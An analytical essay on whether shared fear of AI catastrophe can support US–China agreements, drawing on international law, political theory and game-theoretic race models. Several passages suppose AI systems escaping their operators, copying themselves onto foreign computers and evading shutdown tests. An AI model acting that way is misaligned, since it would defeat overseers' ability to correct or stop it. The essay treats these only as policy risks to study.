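# Shared catastrophic risk as a basis for AI agreements between states with different political systems

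## The claim and the terms needed to test it

States with different political systems and long-standing disputes sometimes agree on measures against a disaster that would hurt them all. A state's political system is how its rulers govern and what limits them. The United States, a liberal democracy, and China, a one-party state, now face the practical question of whether they can reach such agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) while competing to lead in it. Officials and scholars in both countries describe some of the same dangers from AI, and some of them hope that a shared fear can lead the two governments to agreements that their values and ambitions would otherwise rule out.

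The weak form of the claim is only that common fear makes some agreement possible. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, takes this position in Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from shortly before the May 2026 Beijing summit. He thinks the US and China can reduce some AI risks without broad trust or strategic alignment, because terrorists and criminals with AI tools threaten both. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, similarly argues that the powers will keep fighting over chips and capital, but that a handful of outcomes would be catastrophic for all of them at once.

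The strong form of the claim is that shared fear is enough to produce binding limits on AI, meaning limits that states accept as legal duties. Few writers defend it explicitly. Wong (2026), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, comes close in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, where he writes that humanity has no choice but to come together in the face of existential risks. Yet he proposes joint risk indicators, joint work against malicious AI users outside government, and more academic exchange, none of which would bind either government's own AI programme.

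The two forms need different evidence. One clear case in which shared fear of a danger helped bring enemies to an agreement would support the weak form. Under the strong form, shared fear is enough to produce agreement, so a case in which both sides feared the danger and still failed to reach a binding agreement counts against it. There are also positions between the two. For example, fear may contribute to agreement but achieve little until other conditions are present, such as a way to detect cheating.

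### What makes a danger common

A catastrophic transboundary risk is a danger of very large harm that would reach states other than the one where it starts. Lawyers have long worked on less severe transboundary harm. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts rules of international law, set out a general scheme in its *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). The articles define transboundary harm as harm in the territory of a state other than the "state of origin", or in places that other state controls, whether or not the two share a border.

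According to the commentary in the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), "significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. Factory waste that damages farmland in a neighbouring state could qualify. The definition of risk also covers a low probability of disastrous harm, and the risk of an AI catastrophe would fall into that category.

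This body of law fits AI only in part. The Commission limited it to physical consequences that follow from the nature of an activity, not from a later policy decision. In the Commission's example, the articles cover the risk that a weapons stockpile will explode, but not the risk that its owner will go to war. By the same reasoning, they might cover an AI system that escaped its operators and disabled a foreign power grid, but they would not cover a government's decision to attack the grid with AI. The articles have also had little formal effect. In July 2015 the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them.

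The Commission's distinction between the state of origin and the state that suffers matters most for the claim about common fear. Ordinary transboundary harm is typically a dispute between those two. When a factory's smoke drifts across a border, for example, the factory's country keeps the profit, and the neighbour must persuade, pay or sue to stop the smoke. The two states have a common interest in prevention only if the state of origin would also be a victim. Testing the claim therefore means asking whether each AI danger would also hurt the country it came from.

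### Four AI dangers

*The Essential Convergence* (2026), a study from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, compares policy texts from many countries. According to a summary on the ICT4Peace Foundation's website, the same four categories of risk recur in these texts: cyberattack, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. The summary describes all four as hard to contain within national borders. That seems right, but it doesn't establish whether the state of origin would suffer, and the four risks differ greatly in this respect.

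A cyberattack on critical systems, such as power grids or hospitals, travels over networks and through software that many countries share. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence published before December 2025, reports that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminals and state-associated attackers already use AI in their operations. Whether an attack also endangers the country it comes from depends on who attacks. Criminals may hit the country they live in, and malicious code can spread past its target and back to its source. A government that uses a cyberattack as a weapon against a rival expects the rival to bear the harm. But if an attack disturbs nuclear early warning or command, a resulting miscalculation could destroy both sides.

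Biological weapons come closer to a danger that all states share. A contagious pathogen travels with people, and the country where someone releases it would normally suffer first. AI adds another route across borders, because a person in one country can use a model from another, and developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights, the numerical parameters that make it run. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to say how much the need for materials still limits novices. Chemical weapons fall in the same policy category, but a toxic agent mostly harms people near the release. Mainly the know-how crosses the border, and the country that produced the model may suffer no harm.

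Of these dangers, mass manipulation is the one that states have the least shared interest in preventing. AI-made text, voices and video can reach a foreign public cheaply through social media, and a government that runs such a campaign expects to benefit. It would suffer only if others retaliated or the false content spread back to its own citizens. Governments in the two political systems also disagree about what counts as manipulation. An American legislator may worry about forged videos before an election, while a ruling party that controls the press may see uncensored foreign news as manipulation too. Negotiations on manipulation could therefore easily turn into a dispute about censorship.

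Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its operators intend and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Such a system might cross a border by copying itself onto foreign computers or by acquiring resources there. It would also harm the state of origin, probably early, since it would start out on machines in that state's territory. Of the four dangers, this is in principle the most fully shared, but it is also the least certain. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it, though they wrote before the AI incidents of 2026. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by a Chinese writing group with some foreign contributors, likewise treats the conditions that could trigger catastrophic AI risks as poorly understood. Given this uncertainty, a government could share the general fear and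 still believe that its own engineers will keep control and the rival's will not.

### From fear to compliance

The GCSP essay concedes, "Shared anxiety is not a policy." For a shared fear to restrain states, they must recognize the risk, have an interest in reducing it, reach an agreement, and then comply with it.

The International Law Commission treated risk objectively, as what a properly informed observer would have seen, so a danger can exist that the responsible state has never noticed. Diplomacy also depends on governments recognising the danger. Shared risk appreciation exists when two or more governments judge the same danger serious and each knows that the others do. Scientists can help to bring it about through an epistemic community, a network of experts across countries who share a view of a problem and advise their governments on it. The panel that advised Bengio and colleagues,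 with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, is a possible example. Its published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.

Recognition may not turn into interest, because leaders can accept that a danger is real and still expect it to fall on someone else or to arrive after they have left office. They can also value a lead in AI more than reducing a small chance of disaster.

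Even a shared interest in reducing the risk may not produce an agreement. Game theorists, who study choices that depend on what others choose, distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to joint defection. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and otherwise prefers to race. Good information about the other side may be enough to produce restraint in an assurance game, while a prisoner's dilemma also requires some penalty for defection or reward for restraint. Talks can also fail because negotiators cannot define what they want to limit or because a legislature refuses its consent. On military AI, Hass and Chan forecast that neither country is likely at this stage to accept binding limits that could constrain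 its own capabilities.

Agreements can also fail because a party cheats, loses control of its own companies, or leaves when a new leader takes office. When a state does keep to a limit, it may be because it never wanted to exceed it, in which case its compliance is not evidence that fear restrained it.

### A ladder of agreements

An AI constraint is any agreed limit on building, testing, releasing or using AI, from a stated norm to a treaty cap. Agreements on AI vary widely in how much they constrain, and the lowest rungs of the ladder hardly constrain at all:

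- Joint statement: governments declare together that they see a danger or hold a principle.
- Incident channel: governments keep an agreed line for warning each other of dangerous events involving AI, as the United States and China undertook to do in September 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).
- Shared testing practice: governments compare or align the ways in which they test models before release, an exchange that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected with China in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).
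- Prohibition of a use: governments may build a system but promise not to use it for a named purpose, such as a major military operation with no human involved, which Presidents Trump and Xi ruled out in November 2026 by Bessent's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
- Cap on development: governments promise not to build certain systems at all, as in the proposed *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which would prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist.

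The form of a promise matters as well as its rung. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the November talks contained the understanding on military AI. "SI" in that title stands for Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability. The White House text of the September agreement has "SI" where the Chinese government's version has "AI".

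A cap also requires a measurable quantity. One candidate is the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Rules would apply above a set amount, called a compute threshold.

Verification is how one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement, so that it can discover cheating in time to respond. A joint statement needs almost no verification. An incident channel needs a little, since silence may mean that nothing happened or that someone hid an incident. A cap needs the most, because a government that secretly broke it might gain a large lead. AI is also harder to inspect than missile silos, which stay where satellites can photograph them. A model is a set of files that people can copy, and from outside, a training run looks much like other heavy computing in a data centre.

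Inspection also exposes secrets, and states have guarded against that before. The *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* oblige states to exchange information about a hazardous activity and to notify each other of emergencies without delay. But they let a state withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, which covers much of what an AI inspector would want to see. Governments have little practice with verification even at home. The World Internet Conference team assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in verification and compliance.

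### Two political systems, and the other states

An American president can negotiate a treaty, but it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement avoids that vote, but a later president can usually drop it. U.S. states add their own rules. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York has a notification window of about 72 hours. Courts, congressional committees, journalists and former employees can expose a government that breaks its word. The AI companies are private and can sue the government, which often seeks their voluntary cooperation instead of compelling them. According to GCSP, an order that Trump signed in June 2026 rejected mandatory licensing and directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to the most advanced models before release.

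In China the Communist Party directs the state. The standing committee of the national legislature ratifies important treaties, but it does not block the Party leaders' decisions, and no court can overrule them. The leadership can therefore make and reverse commitments quickly. China has no opposition party or independent court that could tell foreigners whether it is keeping a promise. Many leading Chinese AI companies are privately owned, but they can do little to refuse an order from the Party.

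An American promise might therefore be harder to obtain but easier to check than a Chinese one, although neither difference is certain. Local officials and profit-seeking companies can obstruct orders from Beijing, and American agencies have kept large programmes secret for years.

These two states matter most because their companies develop the world's most advanced AI systems, so either state could undo the effect of the other's restraint or safeguards against misuse. Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users pick whichever country's model has the weakest restrictions.

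Other states still matter because developers could escape a two-country cap by moving to a third country, and data centres abroad already rent out computing power. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips in overseas centres that Chinese customers can use, according to The Straits Times. Countries that build no leading models also have some power as buyers. The Strategic Foresight Group argues that states with large markets, public purchasing budgets or digital infrastructure can set safety conditions for the AI they import, and points to Brazil, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea. This pressure can work on a company that wants to sell, but it has much less effect on a secret military programme or a model that anyone can download.

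## Political theory: whether agreement requires shared values

The United States and China disagree about what citizens may say, what the state may demand of them, and who may remove a government. If every agreement required shared answers to these questions, a shared fear of disaster would do little to help them limit AI. Philosophers and legal scholars have studied a similar problem within countries, where people with different religious and moral views have to live under the same laws. Their work describes several ways to agree on a rule without agreeing on values, some of which are likely to last longer than others.

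### Agreement without common values

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy can hold together for generations when its citizens' religious and moral doctrines will never converge. He proposed an overlapping consensus, in which people with opposed doctrines endorse the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. In his example, a religious believer supports basic liberties because her faith requires toleration, and a follower of Kant or Mill supports them because he values autonomy or individuality. A third citizen relies on no wider doctrine and considers the political values sufficient.

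Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts while the balance of power lasts. His typical case is a treaty between two states with opposed aims. They write the terms so that both know neither would gain by a violation. Each then complies out of national interest, which includes its interest in a reputation for honouring treaties. Both are still ready to pursue their goals at the other's expense if conditions change. Rawls argues that toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have been a modus vivendi. Both faiths held that a ruler should repress heresy, so whichever became dominant would have stopped tolerating the other.

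That example provides a test for any agreement, which is whether each party would still support the rule if that party became much stronger than its rival. In an overlapping consensus, each party would, because its reasons for supporting the rule don't depend on its rival's strength.

Rawls wrote about constitutional democracies and left relations between states for later work. The principles in his overlapping consensus include a free press and the right to form opposition parties, so a one-party state could not accept all of them. His idea could still apply to a single rule. For instance, a Communist Party official might oppose releasing engineered pathogens because the Party owes the people protection, and an American might oppose it because every person has a right to life. Each would probably still oppose it if their own country won the AI race. It is harder to find a moral doctrine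 in either country that condemns building very capable AI before a rival does.

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) described a less demanding arrangement, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle what to do and leave open why it is right. People may want to protect endangered species because they feel obliged to nature, want stable ecosystems, or think an obscure species might yield a medicine, and a legislature can pass a law protecting them without choosing between these reasons. Sunstein also describes the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by the punishment they deserved and lacked evidence detailed enough to set sentences by deterrence. They based their guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences.

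Narrow agreements appeal to rival governments because neither has to renounce anything fundamental. Sunstein writes that people whose opponents win on narrow grounds "lose a decision, but not the world." Similarly, Beijing could accept a rule on testing AI models without conceding anything about elections, and Washington could accept it without approving of censorship.

Sunstein also applies his term to agreement on a general principle whose application remains in dispute. For example, people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Legislators create a regulator by agreeing that its rules must be "feasible" or "reasonable", and leave officials to decide what those words require. This can work within a country because a court or agency has the authority to decide what the words mean. The United States and China have no common court that could do so for an AI agreement, so each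 government would interpret the words for itself. An agreement between them would need to specify how its principles apply in practice.

### Applications to AI

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply Sunstein's idea to a dispute between AI policy researchers who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who work on dangers from much more capable future systems. They argue that both groups could back the same policies, for example on military AI or disinformation, without settling which problems matter more. They recommend this approach when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. The United States and China arguably meet both conditions. But unlike the researchers, they are rivals for military power, and an agreement between them might require giving up weapons.

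Stix and Maas concede that such an agreement may break down suddenly, because the parties never established its limits. They regard it as a stopgap, and warn that a hasty one can cut off a debate that would have led both groups to a better policy. The worst case they describe is agreement on a vague principle such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement and changes nobody's conduct. A certification scheme with named safety tests would be specific enough to avoid this.

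ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, come closer to the American and Chinese case. Drawing on a 2019 workshop of scholars from Britain, China and Japan, they argue that people often underestimate how much of the distrust between East Asia and the West comes from misunderstanding rather than real disagreement. Western commentators often assume, for example, that China has lax rules on data privacy, yet its Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps for privacy failings in November 2019. This is limited evidence, because the ban restrained companies, and citizens may also want privacy from the state. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements will remain about the relationship between the individual, society and the state, and that countries can interpret and rank the same principles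 differently.

They also claim that governments can agree on practice while disagreeing about values. They cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which they think would have been impossible if agreement required shared values. The treaty is weak evidence that rivals can agree in this way, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it. More usefully, they suggest starting with agreements to avoid threats to safety, which may be easier to reach than others because people in every culture care about safety. This would help with AI only if the parties mean roughly the same thing by "safety".

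### One clause, two readings

Two governments with different political systems could probably both sign an agreement containing the clause "AI must remain under human control". Engineers in both countries would understand it to mean that the people who operate a system can monitor it, correct it and shut it down. But the clause does not specify which humans should have control.

In a liberal democracy, many people share control of an AI model. Company engineers run it, regulators and courts can restrain the company, and voters can replace the government. Many Americans would see a state that could command every AI system in the country as a danger in its own right. In a one-party state, the ruling party has ultimate control. Its officials might regard a model as uncontrolled if a private company could set its behaviour without their approval, even if the company could switch it off immediately.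 The democratic government could cite the clause to justify independent oversight of the state, while the one-party government could cite it to justify stricter state command of companies.

"Human control" is also ambiguous in military use. It might require a person to approve each strike, or only require a commander to set the rules under which machines select targets. The understanding between Trump and Xi in November 2026, which by Treasury Secretary Bessent's account ruled out major military operations with no human involved, could fit either reading. Positions on autonomous weapons also don't simply follow political systems. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues report that China supported a ban on the battlefield use of fully autonomous weapons, though not on their development or production, while the United States, France and Russia opposed a ban.

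"Safety" is at least as ambiguous. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials can apply it to the stability of Party rule as well as to accidents. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that China's early AI regulations were meant to keep the technology from disrupting existing controls on online information. He adds that many parts of China's approach conflict with American values on free speech and on the state's power over private companies. More recent Chinese rules cover companion chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content, on which American and Chinese regulators might have more in common.

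"Harm" is the hardest word to agree on. If users tricked a Chinese chatbot into giving a frank account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, engineers in China and the United States could both call it a failure of control, because the operators did not intend the answer. A Chinese regulator would also call the answer harmful, but an American regulator would not, and might worry more about the filter that normally blocks it. Liberal democracies also restrict some speech, such as defamation, but they are most reluctant to restrict criticism of the government.

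If a treaty obliged both sides to prevent harm from AI, Beijing could ask American companies to block such answers for Chinese users and call this a treaty duty. If Washington refused, each government could accuse the other of acting in bad faith. Officials running an incident channel would face a smaller version of this problem, since they would have to decide whether to report a burst of forbidden political content. Neither government would have to read the treaty this way, but the wording would allow it, and a government that wanted to justify its conduct would have reason to choose the reading that suited it.

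### "Strategic stability" after the Beijing summit

The US and Chinese governments have already given different meanings to the same phrase. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, both sides spoke of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, explains that the US government had adopted the term "strategic stability" in February 2026 and that "constructive" was added later. Her comments appear in DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

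Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The White House tied "strategic stability" to fairness and reciprocity, and listed aircraft orders, farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment. Liu writes that in Washington the term often implies reducing risk between rival powers. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, defined it much more broadly, to include keeping competition within "proper limits", respecting China's "core interests" and recognising each side's system and path of development. In its account, China called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship, while the White House fact sheet did not mention it.

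An American arms sale to Taiwan would expose the difference. Beijing could call it a violation of the agreed stability, and Washington could answer that it had promised nothing on the subject. American criticism of one-party rule could start a similar dispute, since Wang's version includes respect for each side's system.

Liu calls the outcome a "mutually useful ambiguity". Both leaders could claim success, and she expects that regular contact through the new boards can reduce miscalculation. Vague language can therefore be useful when it opens a channel of communication. But Liu relies on public statements, which governments write partly for audiences at home, and the negotiators may have understood each other better than the texts suggest. If so, the case is a problem for ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues' argument, because better translation and more academic exchange would not remove a difference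 that both governments know about and find convenient.

The ambiguity causes little trouble while nobody has to act on the phrase. But a limit on AI would have to specify what a company or an army may not do, and the two meanings would lead to a dispute as soon as one side did something the other thought was forbidden.

### Whether narrow, physical harms avoid the problem

A sceptic can argue from these cases that even if negotiators leave values out of a text, officials bring them back when they define its terms and divide its benefits. A cap on training computation, for instance, would preserve the lead of whichever country was ahead when it took effect. The country behind might say it would be fair to let it catch up, while the leader might say it had earned its advantage. The two would also disagree about what counts as a fair exchange. Sheehan warns against loosening American controls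 on chip exports in return for more Chinese work on safety, because he doubts that a government would do such work properly as a concession.

Supporters of a narrow agreement can reply that physical harms leave much less room for such disputes. Officials in both countries would count a failed power grid or ten thousand deaths from an engineered virus as a harm, whatever they think about free speech. Negotiators could replace the clause on human control with a duty to show, in a named test, that operators can shut a model down within a set time. Sheehan proposes exchanges on similarly concrete matters, such as how to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator's control. The reply also has an old precedent in Thomas Hobbes, who, as Rawls recounts, based his case for obeying a sovereign on people's fear of death and their wish for a comfortable life because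 he saw no other common ground in a society divided by sect and interest.

The two governments could support the same protocol while fearing different attackers. In the DigiChina collection, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes Beijing's reaction to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the American company Anthropic released to a limited group. Chinese officials first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out. Later they worried that American firms could build such tools and deny them to China while Chinese networks remained exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, escalation and crisis communication. Washington might support it mainly out of fear of Chinese or criminal hackers. This would be what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which the parties accept a common practice for different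 reasons.

The reply is convincing about what counts as harm, but weaker on how likely a harm is and how much proof a government should need before it stops a project. Rawls thought an agreement on principles "worthless" without agreed rules for assessing evidence. He also expected people with conflicting interests to distrust each other's arguments when these rest on speculative and very complex calculations. Forecasts of loss of control closely fit that description. A test that both countries can repeat is better evidence, but they could agree on a poor test, and a model might pass a shutdown test and still be dangerous.

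An agreement narrow enough to cover only physical harm would leave out most mass manipulation, and the country that is ahead in AI would still give up more by pausing.

### If one side gains a decisive lead

An agreement founded on fear is a modus vivendi in its motive, because each side complies to avoid a disaster that would hurt it. Its terms can still be an incompletely theorized agreement on specific practices, since states can share a motive of self-interest without sharing a justification. An overlapping consensus seems possible only for a few rules, such as a ban on releasing engineered pathogens.

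An ordinary truce between rivals does badly on Rawls's test of whether an agreement would survive a shift in power. If one side's AI became so capable that the other could neither catch up nor retaliate effectively, the truce would probably fail, because the leader had complied out of concern for what the other might do. A common danger partly changes this. Catholics and Protestants shared the danger of endless civil war, which a clear victory would have ended. But a country that won the AI race could still suffer a pandemic or lose control of its own systems, so it might still fear the technology after it had stopped fearing its rival.

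That remaining fear gives the leading country a reason to be careful at home, which it can do without a treaty. It could impose limits on the weaker country and exempt itself, or decide that its own engineers can manage risks that others cannot. The weaker country might come to fear domination more than an accident and take greater risks to catch up. Both governments can foresee this before they sign, so the one that expects to lead has reason to want terms it can easily leave, while the one that expects to fall behind has reason to want binding limits in place before the gap opens.

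Rawls thought a modus vivendi could deepen into real allegiance over generations. His example is toleration after the Reformation, which people first accepted reluctantly, as the only alternative to civil strife. In his account, people come to trust others whom they see trying to do their part, and that trust grows as cooperation continues to succeed. Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", could begin a modest version of this process. Each country would reduce AI risks for its own security and learn through regular talks whether the other understood the dangers. Sheehan does not ask the two governments to trust each other, and he treats binding agreements as a bonus.

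Time is the main difficulty. The process Rawls describes takes generations and depends on common political institutions, whereas AI companies replace their leading models within months. One country could gain a decisive lead long before either valued restraint for its own sake. Until both did, compliance would depend on whether restraint still served the leading country's interests.

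## Game theory: how a common danger changes the incentive to race

A government deciding whether to hold back on AI has to guess what its rival will do. Game theory shows that a common danger can make a race worse for everyone without giving any single government a reason to stop. Much depends on whether a state that raced alone would suffer too, and on what each side believes about the other.

### A worked example

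Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing to build the most advanced AI, with payoffs chosen only for illustration. If both choose restraint, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a state a higher payoff whether its rival holds back (5 against 3) or races (1 against 0), so both race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3.

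Now suppose that if anyone races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that costs both states L = 20. The expected loss is p times L, or pL, and a state avoids it only if both hold back. Each state then faces these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 − pL |
| State races | 5 − pL | 1 − pL |

If the rival holds back, restraint is better once pL exceeds 2, which means that p is above 0.10. If the rival races, the danger exists whatever the state does, and racing is still better by 1. So a large enough danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

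The more a state fears the catastrophe, the less trust an agreement needs. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. On average, restraint is worth 3q − (1 − q)pL and racing is worth 1 + 4q − pL, so restraint is the better choice when q is greater than 1/(pL − 1). At p = 0.11 a state must be more than 83% sure that its rival will hold back, but at p = 0.20 it needs to be only 33% sure. At or below p = 0.10, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice.

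These figures assume that both states fear the danger equally. Suppose instead that State A puts p at 0.20 and State B puts it at 0.05. For B, pL is only 1, so racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint 3. B will race whatever A does. A would hold back if B did, but it foresees that B will race, and it prefers −3 from joining the race to −4 from staying out. Both race, although each would have been better off, by its own estimate, under joint restraint.

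Restraint can collapse even if both states put p at 0.20. If each thinks there is a 70% chance that the other puts it at 0.05, each sees at most a 30% chance that the other will show restraint, just short of the 33% it needs to hold back itself. This is why it matters that each government knows the other is worried.

A penalty could keep State B from racing. B gains 1 by racing while State A holds back, so a penalty of more than 1 would remove the temptation if it were sure to follow. If A would detect the cheating only half the time, the penalty would have to be more than 2.

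The game assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger and that a state left behind gets 0. Both assumptions matter a great deal for AI. If a second racer raised the probability of catastrophe by more than five percentage points, a state would do better to stay out even after its rival had started. The score of 0 may be too mild for a state that fears domination. If it scored being left behind at −5, then at p = 0.20 it would need to be 75% sure that its rival would hold back, instead of 33%, before holding back itself. Fear of domination probably rises with fear of catastrophe, because an AI system powerful enough to escape its makers would also be powerful enough to give them control over a rival. Convincing a government of the common danger may therefore also make it more afraid of losing the race.

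### Known and unknown thresholds

In the worked game, the danger appears as soon as anyone races, but many real dangers build up gradually. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett (2013) asked whether fear of crossing a catastrophic threshold could make countries keep a treaty that nobody enforces.

In his model, identical countries each decide how far to cut emissions. Each cut slightly benefits every country by slowing gradual warming, but a country's own costs rise steeply as it cuts more. If total cuts fall short of a threshold, every country also suffers a catastrophic loss, X.

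In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries must together cut emissions by 600 units to avert a catastrophe, or 30 units each. Suppose 19 do so and the last considers cutting only 1 unit, as it would if it ignored the catastrophe. It would save 449.5 in costs and lose 29 in benefits from slower warming, for a net gain of 420.5. But its shortfall would also trigger the catastrophe. If its loss from the catastrophe, X, is greater than 420.5, cheating would leave the country worse off, so it does its share without any court or sanctions. As Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe." A treaty is still useful because no country can avert the catastrophe alone and each needs to know that the others will act.

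Fear of catastrophe is much less effective if X, the loss to each country, is below 420.5. The 20 countries as a group gain from avoiding any catastrophe in which each would lose more than 50. But when the loss is between 50 and 420.5, each country does better by leaving the work to others, even though all want the catastrophe averted. A special treaty can occasionally overcome this, but none can in the example with a threshold of 600.

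Uncertainty about the threshold brings the dilemma back even for very large losses. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 500 to 700 units. To rule out catastrophe, each country must cut 35 units. A country that cuts one unit less saves about 34 and raises the chance of catastrophe by only half a percentage point. By Barrett's formula for a country acting alone, it will cut the full 35 only if the loss from catastrophe, X, is at least 6,800, about 16 times the figure for a known threshold. His table gives 11,560, although the formula seems to support the lower number. Acting together, the countries would want to eliminate the risk even if the loss were a small fraction of either figure.

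Barrett concludes that uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe can make countries want to do more together and yet do less, and laboratory experiments support this conclusion. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be has no such effect, as long as countries act on the average damage it would cause.

AI looks much more like the case with an unknown threshold. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which a developer is safe as long as its systems' capabilities stay below the level it knows how to handle. That level rises with safety research, so the dangerous point moves, and experts disagree about where it lies. A compute threshold in a treaty would not remove this uncertainty, because negotiators would have chosen the number, and training a model with 1% more computation than the treaty allowed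 would add almost no danger.

Some narrower AI dangers might have a more visible threshold. If both governments could test whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, they might agree not to publish the weights of any model that could. Barrett's result suggests that such tests must greatly reduce uncertainty about the threshold before they change anyone's incentives. He also warns that signs of an approaching threshold may come too late to act on.

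Agreements on AI are easier than agreements on climate in one respect, because fewer states are involved. In Barrett's model, a treaty among three or fewer countries can secure full cooperation even when there is no catastrophe to avoid. But the model assumes that states comply with the treaties they sign, and covers only whether they join. With AI, compliance is much of the problem. A secret lead in AI might also threaten other countries' survival, which cheating on emissions usually does not.

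### How racing erodes safety

States in a race also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a contest in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team's score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

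Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three situations: no team knows any team's capability, each knows only its own, or each knows everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

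Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does a higher μ, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by dropping precautions. In these examples, adding teams makes the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does information. When μ = 2, two teams that know nothing about their abilities both take full precautions, since giving up safety would improve their chances too little to justify the risk. If both teams' abilities are known, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity e, up to full safety. This is just high enough that the second team won't try to overtake it by taking more risk. If the two are almost level, the leader abandons nearly all its precautions.

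*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reaches a less gloomy conclusion in a related model of states racing for a dangerous military technology. If states learn that they are far apart, they compete less, but if they learn that they are close, they drastically cut safety. On balance, public information is safer than private information, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Unfortunately, many people who want to race for advanced AI expect that kind of race. Secrecy is also dangerous because a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety.

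These results concern information about who is ahead. Information about the danger works differently. In the worked game, test results that raised State B's estimate of p from 0.05 to 0.20 would make restraint possible. In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate. If American officials showed Chinese colleagues how a model had escaped its test environment, they would also reveal something about how capable American models were.

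In all of these race models, the sides agree about the risk. Teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, but real governments don't have that information.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a new technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks, which might include accidental escalation in a crisis or uncontrolled spread. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. In highly hostile rivalries, by contrast, it seems much less safe to assume that the state behind will wait. Slowing a rival down may therefore make it more cautious in a moderately hostile rivalry, but possibly not in a highly hostile one.

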